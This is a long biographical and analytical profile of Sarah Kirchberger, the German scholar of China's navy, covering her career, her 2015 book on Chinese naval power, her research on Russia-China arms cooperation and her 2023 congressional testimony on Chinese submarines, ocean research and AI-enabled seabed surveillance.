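# Sarah Kirchberger: from Chinese studies to the analysis of China's navy

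## Her training, posts and appointments

Sarah Kirchberger is a German scholar of China who studies the Chinese navy, the arms industry that supplies it and China's military dealings with Russia. She is academic director of the Institute for Security Policy at Kiel University (ISPK). Her main book, *Assessing China's Naval Power* (2015), is a comparative study of China's naval development. In April 2023 she testified on Chinese undersea warfare before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress.

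The naval historian John Sherwood recorded a two-part podcast with her at the institute's offices. *Dr. Sarah Kirchberger PLA Navy Part I* introduces her as "Germany's leading expert on the Chinese Navy". Podcast hosts tend to be generous to their guests, but few others could claim that title. In *China*, an interview with Jan Wiedemann (2018), Kirchberger remarked that only a small number of European experts on the subject also had Chinese language skills. Wiedemann, co-publisher of the magazine *Naval Forces*, was about to chair a maritime security conference in Hamburg where she would speak, and he asked how she had come to the field. Her answer explains career moves for which her official biographies give only dates.

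### Chinese studies in Hamburg, Taipei and Trier

Kirchberger studied mainly sinology, the academic study of China through its language, history and texts, along with political science and archaeology, at Hamburg, Taipei and Trier. According to Policy Forum's *Sarah Kirchberger*, she held a scholarship from the German Academic Scholarship Foundation from 1994 to 2003. The foundation is Germany's largest funder of gifted students and also supports doctoral candidates. She took her master's degree in 1999, so the scholarship presumably covered much of her doctoral work.

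The German Maritime Institute, where she is now vice president, lists her degrees and posts with dates. For her 1999 degree from Hamburg, it gives "Pre- and Early History" where other biographies give archaeology. Both terms refer to the same subject, since "Pre- and Early History" is the name under which German universities teach the archaeology of early Europe. Her degree covered three subjects, which was normal because German master's degrees at the time usually combined one major with two minors.

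In Taipei she attended the Mandarin Training Center, a well-known language school, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dr. Sarah Kirchberger*. She told Wiedemann that she had spent a long time there and had also done several periods of field research in the People's Republic. So she knew both sides of the Taiwan Strait first-hand before she wrote about either, which mattered for her thesis comparing the two political systems.

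She began her doctoral studies at Trier, where she was a research assistant in East Asian politics from 2000, according to the German Maritime Institute. She completed them at Hamburg, receiving a doctorate in sinology in 2004. Her dissertation dealt with informal institutions in China and Taiwan, the unwritten rules that political actors follow in practice. In 2018 she described her work in this period, which did not involve ships, as an effort to understand how the Communist Party of China operates.

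### Three years with a warship builder

From 2007 to 2010 Kirchberger worked for Blohm + Voss, a Hamburg shipyard that then belonged to the German naval shipbuilder ThyssenKrupp Marine Systems (TKMS). Her biographies name the yard, the parent company or both, but they all refer to the same job. The Alphen Group's *Sarah Kirchberger* places her in the surface vessel division, which handled ships such as frigates and corvettes rather than submarines.

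Sources describe her job there slightly differently. Most of her biographies call her a "naval analyst", but she told Wiedemann that she had been a "sales analyst", and the German Maritime Institute places her in the strategic marketing department. The organisers of SMM, a maritime trade fair in Hamburg, give the fullest description in *Dr Sarah Kirchberger on “Weaponization of AI in the Maritime Domain”*, a notice for one of her talks. They write that she analysed naval developments worldwide together with the yard's technical departments and its naval sales executives.

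That makes the titles easy to reconcile. A yard that wants to export warships needs someone to study which foreign navies are likely to buy, what they already own, what worries them and what rival builders can offer. "Naval analyst" describes the subject of that work and "sales analyst" its purpose. Her own label, "sales analyst", is less flattering but probably more informative, because it explains why a sinologist with no engineering degree would have spent three years in regular contact with engineers.

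It also explains her change of field. In the export business, she told Wiedemann, she met "a very different side of China", a rising technological power whose rapid armament alarmed its neighbours. Those neighbours were potential customers for warships. She had spent a decade studying the party's internal workings, and now saw China from the viewpoint of governments that felt they had to arm against it.

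The Alphen Group mentions that Kirchberger was also a senior research associate at Ruhr University Bochum, a German university with a long tradition in East Asian studies. It gives no dates, and the German Maritime Institute's list omits the job. The job could fit either between her doctorate in 2004 and her start at the shipyard in 2007, or in the much shorter gap between the end of her Hamburg professorship and her start in Kiel in 2017.

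### The junior professorship at Hamburg

Kirchberger returned to the University of Hamburg in 2010 as junior professor for contemporary China at its Asia-Africa Institute. English-language biographies call the post "assistant professor", which is roughly equivalent, and give her field as either sinology or contemporary China.

Until the early 2000s, a German academic who wanted a full professorship normally had to write a second major thesis after the doctorate, the *Habilitation*, often while working under an established professor. The junior professorship, which a federal reform introduced in 2002, offers an alternative. The holder teaches and does research independently, usually for three years and then for up to three more if an evaluation goes well. But many of these posts had no tenure track, so junior professors whose terms ended had to win a chair somewhere or find other work.

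Kirchberger held her post for six years, the usual maximum. Her biographies give no reason for her departure, but the length of her stay is consistent with a contract that expired.

She described these years to Wiedemann as a return to China "from a purely academic perspective", with an emphasis on recent history. SMM dates the start of her research on Chinese naval development to 2011, and she gave the same date in the interview, counting back seven years from 2018. She therefore began this research after leaving the shipyard, though her interest in the subject clearly dates from her time there. She recalled that hardly anyone in Germany cared about the Chinese navy or the South China Sea when she started.

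In the resulting 2015 book, she tried to use what she had learned at each stage of her career. Few other people could have tried this, because sinologists rarely see how a company designs and sells a frigate, and people in the warship trade seldom read Chinese. Her three years in a shipyard's marketing department are best taken as giving her familiarity with how warships are developed, rather than engineering expertise.

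### Kiel, and the question of her title

Kirchberger joined ISPK in 2017. The institute dates from 1982 and does policy-oriented research on international security, with German foreign and defence policy as a main concern. *University of Kiel*, an EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium entry in a directory of European research institutes, lists four specialised departments, which cover maritime strategy, the Asia-Pacific, conflict analysis and crisis management, and terrorism and radicalisation.

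She took over the Asia-Pacific department, whose English name varies from page to page but is most often "Center for Asia-Pacific Strategy and Security". Her listed topics there were China's military development, maritime security in the region, arms development across Asia, transatlantic cooperation on China, and territorial conflicts in East and Southeast Asia, including the one between China and Taiwan. ISPK already had a separate maritime centre. Its head, Johannes Peters, works on undersea warfare and manages the Kiel International Seapower Symposium, an annual conference on maritime security. Kirchberger therefore joined as the China specialist at an institute that already had naval expertise.

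A working paper from the year of her move combines strategic analysis with her knowledge of the party's domestic politics, which she had studied for years. In *Wer kreist wen ein?* ("Who is encircling whom?"), a paper on relations between China and Japan for the Federal Academy for Security Policy, the German government's training centre in the field, Kirchberger (2017) argued that Japan is central to China's sense of encirclement by American allies. Japan's growing military role and its arms cooperation with other US partners, she wrote, had sharpened it. But she separated China's legitimate security interests from nationalist, anti-Japanese propaganda, which she said appeared to serve as a distraction from problems at home.

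Her answers to Wiedemann the following year show the same mixture. She noted that the Chinese navy claimed to have a combat system comparable to the American AEGIS, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. But outsiders can see only the radar antennas on the mast and the launch cells for the missiles, and she could not tell from open sources whether the system works reliably in realistic operations. She said she was assuming that the American ships were ahead, because their system had been in service longer. On China's aims, she explained the official slogan "democratisation of international relations" as meaning a world with several great powers instead of one.

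Her current title is not obvious, because biographies from different dates are still in circulation. Some list her as head of the Asia-Pacific department and others as academic director, while an undated entry from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium still lists Joachim Krause as academic director. Krause was professor of political science at Kiel from 2001 to 2016.

The dated list from the German Maritime Institute resolves most of this. It lists her as department head from 2017 to 2023 and as director of ISPK since 2023. The same page announces events for November 2026, so the list is unlikely to be badly out of date. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls her academic director, which distinguishes her from ISPK's managing director, named in the consortium's entry as Stefan Hansen. Her present title is therefore academic director, and Krause's listing is outdated.

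None of these biographies gives the month of the change. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission still introduced her as head of Asia-Pacific Strategy and Security at its April 2023 hearing, which suggests that she took over later that year. This isn't conclusive, because witnesses often submit their biographies well before they appear.

### Appointments outside the institute

Kirchberger has been vice president of the German Maritime Institute, an association founded in 1973 and based in the naval town of Wilhelmshaven, since 2020. It has around 200 supporting members from the navy, politics, business and academia, publishes the magazine *marineforum* and runs conferences. The association describes itself in *Das Deutsche Maritime Institut* as an "informative forum" and expressly not as a classic academic think tank.

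As vice president, she sits on its Presidium, which issues guidelines and recommendations, while a separate board of directors handles organisation and administration. Her role is therefore advisory and representative. The president, Karsten Schneider, is a retired rear admiral, as is more or less customary, and eight of the eleven board members hold a naval rank. A civilian with a doctorate in sinology is unusual among them, and her appointment is a fair sign that German naval circles take her work seriously.

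Since 2021 she has also been a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security in Washington. "Nonresident" means that she keeps her post in Kiel and contributes from there, typically by writing and speaking at events. Through this connection she co-wrote *The China Plan* (2021). The Atlantic Council's *Sarah Kirchberger* presents it as a blueprint for a common approach by the United States and its partners to what it ranks as their most serious set of challenges since the Cold War. Because the report recommends a policy to those governments, it is advocacy as much as analysis, and her work on China includes this kind of writing as well as academic research.

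Two other affiliations are less important in her career. SMM lists her as a visiting research fellow at the European Institute for Chinese Studies (EURICS), a Paris institute that hosts scholars working on China, but gives no dates. She is also affiliated with the Alphen Group, an informal network of European and North American security specialists who discuss and publish on transatlantic defence. The group publishes her profile but does not specify any office or duties for her there.

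Kirchberger first testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2023, as the commission noted at the time. None of her biographies mentions an expert hearing in the Bundestag, the German parliament. She may still have given evidence at one, because German scholars routinely advise on legislation this way and short biographies often leave such hearings out.

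## The 2015 book on Chinese naval power and the later work on Russia

People usually compare navies by counting their ships. In *Assessing China's Naval Power* (2015), Kirchberger also asked the harder question of what a country needs to build such ships and keep them running. Her answer covers money, technology, industry and foreign partners. Warships are very expensive, and few countries build them alone. A domestic yard may build the hull while the engines, radar or missiles come from abroad. She thought these requirements were still overlooked in China's case.

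China's experience in 1989 shows why they matter. After the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, the United States and its European allies stopped selling arms to China. Chinese yards were working on destroyers that needed American gas turbines, the jet-like engines that drive large warships at high speed. The embargo disrupted those programmes, but a count of China's ships would not have shown this until the new destroyers failed to appear.

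The book is historical and comparative throughout. Kirchberger finds it unsurprising that the world's leading trading nation wants a strong navy, and she regards China's military weakness after about 1850 as the anomaly. In one of her more unexpected comparisons, she compares Taiwan to Finland, which fought the Soviet Union alone in the Winter War of 1939–40 and never became part of the Soviet bloc. She considers Taiwan's position much less dire because it has stronger forces and de facto American protection. The parallel is limited, since an island is harder to invade than a country with a long land border, but easier to blockade.

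### What makes a naval technology important

Kirchberger also wanted to give other researchers criteria for rating the strategic value of a naval technology. In her writing from these years, a technology's importance depends on what a country wants its forces to do and on how much else would stop working without it. Because China has disputes over Taiwan and in the East and South China Seas, the technologies critical to it include powerful radars, encrypted data links, satellites and missiles that can keep American ships at a distance. She also considers how hard a technology is to make, copy and maintain. Gas turbines rate highly on both counts, because a large warship is useless without its engines and fewer than ten suppliers in the world can build them.

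She has ranked whole countries using tiers devised by the political scientist Keith Krause. States in the top tier innovate at the technological frontier. Those in the second can build frontier weapons with know-how from others, while those in the third copy existing designs without mastering the process behind them. As late as 2017 she put China in the third tier in many high-end fields, though she thought it might be in the top tier for anti-ship ballistic missiles.

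A warship's combat system is a good test of this approach. A photograph shows the hull, the missile cells and the flat panels of a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning an antenna. But it doesn't show the parts of the system that connect the radar to the missiles.

The difficult part is linking the radar to the ship's missiles. Suppose the radar picks up an aircraft and several missiles. Software has to merge the reports from different sensors into one track for each object, identify which objects are hostile and which will arrive first, and assign a weapon to each threat. It also has to help guide the interceptors while new targets keep appearing. A ship with an excellent radar and excellent missiles can still fail if the data arrive late or the software loses a track, and photographs of the ship don't reveal these weaknesses.

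Kirchberger draws the combat systems of Chinese destroyers as chains of functions, running from the sensors through the ship's command computers to the weapons, and examines where the parts came from. These diagrams show what each system is for and which foreign suppliers the navy needed, but not how well the systems work in battle.

Her time at the shipyard is probably most useful here. Springer, the publisher, advertises the book's "industry perspective" and her first-hand experience of naval shipbuilding. A yard's customers pay for a working ship, and much of the job is system integration, or getting equipment from different makers to work together. Someone who had spent three years near that work would be slow to treat a new radar panel as proof of a new capability.

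Springer's page for the book praises her "transparent criteria" but quotes no reviews, so the praise is only the publisher's own. One weakness of the approach is that an analyst who treats continued imports as a sign that domestic industry can't yet deliver will recognize its progress late, because a navy may go on buying abroad for years after its own engineers have solved the problem.

### Her assessments in 2018

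In 2018, Wiedemann asked Kirchberger to compare China's forces with those of the United States, Russia and Japan. Her answers, from that August, are clear enough to check against later events.

She said China was still in a phase of "developmental catch-up", though it was moving fast and its leaders were willing to pay. The United States was far superior overall and had strong alliances in the region, but China would have a home advantage in the South China Sea over American forces operating from ships and a few overseas bases. American units could no longer operate close to Chinese territory without concern.

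Kirchberger ranked Russia behind China in everything except nuclear weapons, because China spent more on equipment and training and because Russia had lost its Ukrainian suppliers and come under Western embargoes since 2014. She described Japan's forces as very well equipped and professional, but limited by a military spending cap of 1% of GDP.

Kirchberger judged the Type 052C and 052D destroyers roughly comparable to the American Arleigh Burke class, provided the Chinese combat system did what the navy claimed. The larger Type 055, she wrote, corresponded to the American Ticonderoga-class cruisers. She considered solving any remaining problems with system integration "only a matter of time". She added that Russia had no comparable combat system.

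The ranking has held up fairly well. By 2024 the Chinese navy had more ships than the American one and Chinese yards could build more, though Kirchberger still expected the United States to keep its lead in quality for the foreseeable future. Japan has since given up its spending ceiling. Sharman and Erickson (2025), of the US Naval War College, argue that the PLA Navy (the navy of China's People's Liberation Army) will have limited combat power overseas without suitable foreign ports where its ships can repair and rearm, a limit Kirchberger had touched on only indirectly. The home advantage she described in the South China Sea doesn't extend to operations far from China. Her forecast about system integration is the hardest to check, for the same reason the systems were hard to judge in 2018.

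### Russia, Ukraine and the Chinese fleet

In the same interview, Kirchberger herself asked what would happen if Russia and China made fuller use of their combined military strengths. A project on the subject began the following year, run by Kirchberger and Svenja Sinjen of the Foundation for Science and Democracy in Kiel. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats, paid for much of it. A workshop in Berlin in January 2020 brought together 24 experts and 11 officials. In the book that followed, *Russia-China Relations* (2022), Kirchberger, Sinjen and Wörmer asked how outsiders can tell real strategic trust between the two governments from gestures meant to frighten the West.

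The editors looked at fields that both countries had once considered too sensitive for cooperation. If Russia now shared what it used to withhold, the relationship had changed. Experts disagreed widely at the time. One Russian analyst had spoken of an alliance as early as 2007, while others thought there would never be one. The editors suspected that Western writers had paid too little attention to the arms industry, which is the subject of Kirchberger's own chapter.

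Kirchberger reports that Russia sold China between $1 billion and $3 billion worth of arms a year from 2000 to 2011, while Ukraine's sales averaged a few hundred million dollars. But Ukraine may well have mattered more to the Chinese navy, because it sold components and expert knowledge that Russia was unwilling to provide. Russia mostly sold complete weapons of older design and withheld its best technology.

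Ukraine had inherited about a third of the Soviet arms industry, including things it had no use for. One was an unfinished aircraft carrier, which it sold to China in 1998. China completed the ship as the Liaoning, its first carrier, and modelled its first home-built carrier on it. In 1997 the Ukrainian firm Zorya-Mashproekt had sold China a naval gas turbine and a licence to produce it, which eased the shortage caused by the embargo.

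In 2004, China obtained a prototype phased-array radar and its design documents from Kvant, a Ukrainian design bureau. A research institute in Nanjing then developed the Type 346 radar, apparently using both. Later versions equip the destroyers that protect China's carriers. The Chinese counterpart to AEGIS, which Kirchberger had compared with the American original in 2018, therefore seems to owe a good deal to a Ukrainian design.

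Her evidence on Russia includes an inference from China's ship purchases. China ordered two Russian Sovremenny-class destroyers in 1996 and two more in 2002, even though it was by then developing three destroyer classes of its own. She considers it "safe to conclude" that China was not fully satisfied with any of the three. That is likely, but "safe" is a little strong, because the Russian ships also carried supersonic anti-ship missiles, which a navy might want even if it were satisfied with its own ships.

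They also carried the Mineral-ME, a radar that can direct missiles at ships beyond the horizon, which led to a dispute. An unnamed Russian industry source told the magazine *Kanwa Asian Defence* that China had bought eight sets and enough spare parts to assemble several more. China then asked Russian engineers to fix faults, which they traced to Chinese imitation parts. Almost identical radars soon appeared on Chinese frigates, and the Chinese side said it had designed them itself. The details deserve some caution because the source was a seller with a grievance, but anyone could see that the radars looked alike.

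The trade between Russia and China shrank from about 2005 to 2012, partly because of such disputes and partly because China could make more for itself. Kirchberger argues that Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 then changed the incentives. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia. Russia and Ukraine broke off their arms trade, and the loss of Ukrainian gas turbines affected 31 of the 54 surface warships Russia was then acquiring. China was already producing Ukrainian turbines under licence.

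Under sanctions, Russia became less reluctant to share its most advanced weapons with China. In 2015 it agreed to sell China 24 Su-35 fighters and six battalions of the S-400, its most advanced air defence system, for an estimated $3 billion. Talks had dragged on since at least 2008 because some in the Russian arms industry resisted, until the Kremlin intervened. Kirchberger noticed that China had ordered six spare engines per fighter instead of the usual two, and suggested that it might want them for its own J-20 stealth fighter. By 2019 Russia was helping China build an early warning system against ballistic missiles, and later there was talk of developing a submarine together.

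She takes this as a sign of growing strategic trust, which is the most debatable step in her argument. A seller under sanctions may sell its best missiles without trusting the buyer. Some of her own evidence suggests distrust. In 2020 Russian authorities detained a prominent Arctic scientist, Valery Mitko, on suspicion of passing China secrets about detecting submarines. Soon afterwards Russia held back further S-400 deliveries, officially because of the pandemic. The early warning system is better evidence of trust than the arms sales, because it directly concerns nuclear deterrence.

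China also tried to gain from Ukraine's situation, with less success. A Chinese company, Beijing Skyrizon, bought a large stake in the aircraft engine maker Motor Sich. A Kyiv court froze the shares in 2017 on national security grounds, and in 2021 Ukraine returned the firm to state ownership. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Taipei Times (2022) reported that the war could largely end a trade that had helped modernise China's forces for two decades. Kirchberger also expected the war to speed up Ukraine's turn away from China.

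### Alliance or rivalry?

Contributors to the 2022 volume disagreed on the question in its subtitle, *Emerging Alliance or Eternal Rivals?* Edward Lucas and Bobo Lo found a striking lack of cooperation between Russia and China in Central and Eastern Europe, while the chapters on the arms trade and nuclear deterrence report unprecedented trust. In the conclusion, Kirchberger, Sinjen and Barry Pavel of the Atlantic Council suggest that military cooperation may be the most reliable sign of strategic trust. They describe the evidence for a full military alliance as "not yet entirely compelling", but too strong to dismiss.

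They also doubt that the question in the subtitle is the most useful one. In his chapter on earlier pacts between authoritarian governments, Joachim Krause points out that even short-lived ones caused massive destruction within a few years. The danger for NATO would be simultaneous attacks by Russia in Europe and China in the western Pacific, which would not require a lasting alliance. The last part of the book is openly policy advice, including a call for Europe to rearm.

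Andrew Erickson, one of the Naval War College scholars mentioned above, welcomed the book on his website. *Timely, Insightful Volume* (Erickson, 2022) is more an endorsement than a review, because Erickson gives his opinion in the title and then reproduces a description of the contents.

The book went to the printers in late 2021, so the editors could add only brief remarks about the invasion. In August 2022, Kirchberger said more in Kuo (2022), an interview for *The Diplomat* also titled *Russia-China Relations*. She saw many indications that Russia would not have attacked when it did without at least tacit Chinese approval. She said that Beijing had probably expected a short war and that China had not dared to give Russia open military support. She also thought the war had made simultaneous attacks in Europe and Asia less likely in the medium term.

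Chinese support for Russia has grown since then. In *Partnership Short of Alliance*, a report for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Rácz and Hrytsenko (2025) describe China as a key enabler of Russia's war effort, especially for the arms industry. Yet they consider a functioning, institutionalised alliance extremely unlikely. Beijing still refuses to recognise any of Russia's territorial gains since 2014. Joint exercises, which make up much of Kirchberger's list of milestones in the relationship, serve more to impress outsiders than to help the two forces fight together.

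Her work on the arms industry has held up better. In her chapter of *Russia-China Relations*, she had already suggested that the two countries might soon swap their traditional roles, with China supplying Russia. She expected this to happen first in electronic components, marine diesel engines and internet control.

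## Undersea warfare, shared research and AI at sea

A submarine's survival depends mostly on how much noise it makes, so photographs reveal even less about it than about a destroyer. Kirchberger discussed submarines in her testimony to the USCC on 13 April 2023. The hearing examined whether export controls and investment rules could slow China's military progress. She spoke on a panel about technical obstacles, alongside specialists in space, aviation and AI.

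### Judging submarines without classified data

Kirchberger's (2023) written testimony, *China's Undersea Warfare*, first lists its sources, which include satellite images, Chinese engineering journals, news reports in several languages, job adverts and brochures from arms fairs. She also interviewed unnamed submarine specialists from industry and the armed forces. She had no classified data. Western navies have measured Chinese submarines at sea but keep the results secret, as the Chinese navy does with its own evaluations. She calls the resulting gap in her knowledge "likely considerable".

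Her main finding is that China's technological gap with the United States in undersea warfare has been large but is shrinking. China had at least 70 active submarines, one of the largest fleets in the world. But only eight or nine were nuclear-powered attack submarines, compared with about 50 American ones, and China had one yard to build them while the United States had two. China's ballistic missile submarines have a bulky missile compartment, the "turtle" back, which makes them noisy at higher speeds. China was also weak at finding other countries' submarines. She cites a Chinese professor, Tu Liangcheng, who said in 2016 that China was 30 years behind the United States at this.

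Much of the Chinese effort is a response to geography. The waters off China's coast are mostly shallow and crowded. Its submarines can reach the open Pacific only through straits in the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, and American and allied forces watch those straits closely. In the transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked Kirchberger why China should master submarine hunting faster than the United States, which had needed decades. She replied that China had a different task. The US Navy operates across the world's oceans, while China mainly wants to control the waters near home. Small diesel submarines suit this well, and even the best forces struggle to find them in such noisy shallows.

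Kirchberger judges new Chinese submarine designs partly by how many boats the navy orders. If the navy keeps building a few boats of each slightly altered version, the design probably still has flaws, whereas a long production run suggests that the navy is satisfied. She took this rule from China's surface ships. It is a sensible way around the secrecy, but a navy may also build few submarines because it lacks yard space. That is a real possibility for China's nuclear submarines, which are all built at one yard.

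### The engine for Thailand's submarine

Her most instructive reasoning concerns the diesel engine for a submarine that Thailand ordered from China in 2017. The submarine was an S26T, an export version of the Yuan class, and the contract specified a German engine, the MTU 396, which China had built under licence for decades. The 1989 arms embargo had not stopped this trade, but now the German government refused an export licence. Khaosod English's *Thailand Approves Major Military Purchases Amid Regional Tensions* (2025) attributes the refusal to EU restrictions on arms exports to China, and says that construction stopped in 2021. China offered its own CHD620 engine instead, which Thailand considered "unproven" and was still hesitating to accept in March 2023.

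Kirchberger inferred from that word that the CHD620 had probably never been in a submarine, because a customer would hardly call an engine unproven if Chinese submarines were already using it. China therefore seemed to have developed its own submarine diesel only very recently. This surprised her, because a German submarine designer had told her that the technology was relatively old and "not too complicated to master". When she asked what might worry a buyer, the designer named the exhaust. A diesel submarine runs its engines just below the surface, taking in air through a tube, and has to push the exhaust gas out against water pressure. A malfunction in the exhaust system would endanger the crew.

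The first step of this inference is strong. But, as with other imports, the navy's long reliance on the German design does not prove that Chinese engineers were unable to replace it. Thailand's hesitation may also have been partly a bargaining tactic.

The dispute went on for more than two years after she testified. In October 2023 the Thai defence minister said the government would postpone the submarine and buy a Chinese frigate instead, Janes reported. By July 2024 the submarine was under consideration again. It was 64% complete and Thailand had already paid 7.7 billion baht, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Cabinet to Consider Revised Controversial Submarine Deal with China* (2024). The Thai navy proposed accepting the Chinese engine, with a guarantee of eight years instead of two, and allowing another 1,217 days for the work.

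The cabinet approved the new engine and the extension in August 2025, as The Diplomat reported in *Thailand's Cabinet Approves Changes to Troubled Chinese Submarine Deal* (2025). That November, an official at the Chinese builder told Janes (2025) that workers were fitting the engine and that the submarine would be delivered by the end of 2028. The official expected Thailand to see how the first submarine performed before ordering more.

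The proposed eight-year guarantee fits Kirchberger's reading well, since a buyer would need it less if the engine had a long service record elsewhere. But the sale went ahead, so the lack of a German engine only delayed the export. Outsiders won't know how reliable the Chinese engine is until the Thai navy has used it for some years.

Air-independent propulsion (AIP), which lets a diesel submarine stay submerged for weeks, took China much longer. An ordinary diesel engine needs air, so after two or three days the submarine must come near the surface to recharge its batteries. A Stirling engine instead burns fuel with oxygen carried in tanks. The heat expands a sealed gas, which drives pistons to generate electricity. China apparently imported the technology legally from Sweden in the 1980s, but needed about two decades, until 2005, to turn it into a working submarine system.

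Kirchberger finds this slow for a principle that dates from the nineteenth century, but Sweden first put a Stirling system to sea in a submarine only in the late 1980s, so China was copying a fairly new application of it. Her comparison with China's neighbours is more telling, because by 2023 Japan had submarines with lithium-ion batteries and South Korea had both these and fuel cells, while China had neither in service. She expected China to master the batteries eventually and perhaps skip fuel cells, which are harder to copy.

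### How ocean research helps submarines

She told the commission that the transfers that mattered most to China's undersea forces had been legal. They included the German diesels, the Swedish AIP, and sonars from the United States, France and Russia. Scientific research is a harder case, because the people involved may not realise they are transferring anything of military value.

Undersea warfare and ocean research are connected mostly through acoustics. The speed of sound in the sea depends on temperature, salinity and pressure, so sound bends as it passes between layers of water. A submarine beneath a sharp change in temperature can be almost inaudible to a ship above it, while in other conditions sound carries very far. Knowing the layers helps a submarine's crew choose where to hide and its hunters work out where to listen. Both also need maps of the seabed and a record of the normal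 background noise from marine life and earthquakes. Oceanographers collect the same information for civilian purposes, including climate research.

Kirchberger gives several examples. In 2019 a researcher at Jacobs University in Bremen co-wrote a study of software for underwater robots with colleagues from Chinese universities. An Australian database rates those universities as "high risk" for their military ties. A well-known German climate modeller published with Chinese specialists in underwater sound. Chinese scientists mapped parts of the South China Sea with echo sounders from Kongsberg, a Norwegian company. Teledyne, another Western manufacturer, announced that a Chinese unmanned boat had used its equipment to survey Antarctic waters. A naval research institute of the PLA had helped develop the boat.

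These cases show contact between civilian science and organisations with military ties, but she does not show that any of the joint papers improved a Chinese submarine. Her definition is also very broad. She writes that basically all research producing data on a sea area could become dual-use. That may be true, but it doesn't help a scientist decide which projects to turn down. Most of her examples involve underwater sound, robots or detailed seabed maps, which suggests a narrower test.

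There is a good case for continuing to work with Chinese oceanographers. Ocean currents cross borders, and climate models need measurements from waters that China surveys and others often can't. Kirchberger acknowledged at the hearing that many people consider such cooperation essential. Much of the data is already public. Argo, an international programme that includes China, has thousands of drifting floats that measure temperature and salinity, and anyone can download the results. Ending joint projects would not keep those data from the Chinese navy, and Western scientists would lose access to Chinese work.

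### Four proposals to Congress

Kirchberger wanted companies and scientists to know whom they were dealing with, but she did not ask for a ban on joint research. Her first proposal was a public database of organisations that contribute to Chinese undersea warfare, including their aliases and shareholdings. One maker of underwater communication equipment started out in 1993 as Gansu Sanxing Petrochemical and has changed its name at least twice since. A foreign university without Chinese speakers would struggle to work out what the company does now.

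The existing tools have gaps. Kirchberger said she constantly used the databases of ASPI, an Australian research institute, but its tracker covers universities rather than businesses. The US Entity List names organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. According to her table of Chinese organisations, the list apparently omits the yard that builds all of China's nuclear submarines.

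Keeping a database up to date would be hard because China is closing off the sources. She told the commissioners that firms had taken down their websites and that China was restricting access to its main database of scientific journals. She had turned to company profiles that Chinese securities firms write for investors, but said these would probably disappear too because she had mentioned them publicly. Gregory Allen, the AI specialist on her panel, later wrote to the commission that Chinese web pages sometimes change or vanish after a think tank cites them. A public database could speed up these removals, since every organisation listed would learn that outsiders had identified it.

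She suggested workshops in which intelligence and law enforcement officers would take industry executives through real cases where export controls had failed or never existed. Commissioner Randall Schriver was not optimistic that companies would take part, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *China Commission Warns of China's Near Parity with US In Advanced Tech*. When he asked what the United States could still control, she replied that in some sectors it was already too late.

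She also proposed awareness courses for civilian researchers, modelled on Finland's national defence courses, which teach senior people from all parts of society about security. Her last proposal was a minimum cyber security standard for universities, such as two-factor login for email, with help from the security services. This is probably the easiest of the four proposals to defend, since it would protect researchers whether or not they work with China.

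She also wanted allies to act together, because the relevant undersea technology is scattered across many countries. In the Thai case, for example, the engine was German, so Washington could not have refused the licence. *The China Plan*, which she co-wrote, applies the idea of joint action to China policy as a whole.

### Later work on submarines

In September 2023 the China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College published Kirchberger's *China's Submarine Industrial Base*, a longer study that builds on the testimony. It examines the shipyards and research institutes behind the submarines. All three yards that build them had expanded, and the new yard in Wuhan was about ten times as large as the old one. But Kirchberger found "surprising weaknesses" in propulsion and quieting. In January 2018, for example, Japanese forces reportedly tracked a Chinese nuclear submarine for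 two days until it surfaced in full view.

She contrasts such incidents with the claims of Ma Hongwei, a PLA colonel who promised six "world-leading" technologies for the next class of attack submarine. She treats these claims cautiously because China's leaders want to advertise breakthroughs and routinely spread disinformation about weapons. She gives more weight to Chinese engineers who describe unsolved problems. This is reasonable because people are usually more credible when they admit problems than when they boast, though engineers who want research money also have a motive to emphasize those problems.

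One long footnote describes a mistaken assessment by Christopher Carlson, a submarine analyst. In 2017 he examined satellite images of a large new hall at the yard in Huludao and doubted that it was for nuclear submarines, because the foundations looked too weak to carry one. In January 2023 the yard launched a submarine from that hall. Carlson told Kirchberger that Chinese builders had been using concrete at least twice as strong as he had assumed. The two later wrote an article together on the "Type 041", a newer Chinese submarine, and in 2024 she also published an article in *SIRIUS*, a German journal of strategic analysis.

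American officials still describe the balance much as she did. In March 2026 a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026) said the United States still had significant advantages under water but would lose them if it did not maintain them. Vice Admiral Seif (2026), in *VADM Seif Testimony*, pointed to China's growing submarine fleet and its investment in seabed sensors. As a submarine commander, Seif has an interest in stressing the threat, but Kirchberger had reached similar conclusions without his classified data.

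### Artificial intelligence at sea

Kirchberger was scheduled to give a talk, "Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Maritime Domain", at an online conference on 5 February 2021, two years before the hearing. Naval Forces' *MS&D 2021 International Conference on Maritime Security and Defence* (2021) contains only an abstract of the talk. In it, she expected AI to matter most in unmanned systems and maritime domain awareness (knowing what is happening at sea). The rest is mainly questions, including which technical bottlenecks remained.

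Her testimony covers domain awareness in more detail. China is building an ocean surveillance network, at a reported cost of more than 2 billion yuan, to detect foreign submarines in nearby waters. Sensors on the seabed, buoys and unmanned vehicles would record sounds and measure water conditions. Satellites would help carry the data to computing centres. In multistatic detection, one device sends out a pulse of sound and others listen from different places for the echo. A submarine that reflects little sound back to the sender may still reflect it towards another device.

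All this produces far more data than people can review, so the computing centres need AI to pick submarines out from the background. Civilian scientists are already building some of the tools. The Institute of Oceanology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs a cloud platform that combines ocean data, including 353 sets of ship surveys, with services for developing AI. Kirchberger considers the platform obviously useful for undersea warfare.

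At the hearing, chairman Carolyn Bartholomew asked which future Chinese technology worried the witnesses most. Kirchberger chose this network over any new submarine. If it worked, she said, China could detect everyone else's submarines in some coastal waters while nobody could detect its own. She wondered whether the United States could restrict the data links, computing power or algorithms the network needs, but said she was not an AI expert and could not say which chips or methods mattered.

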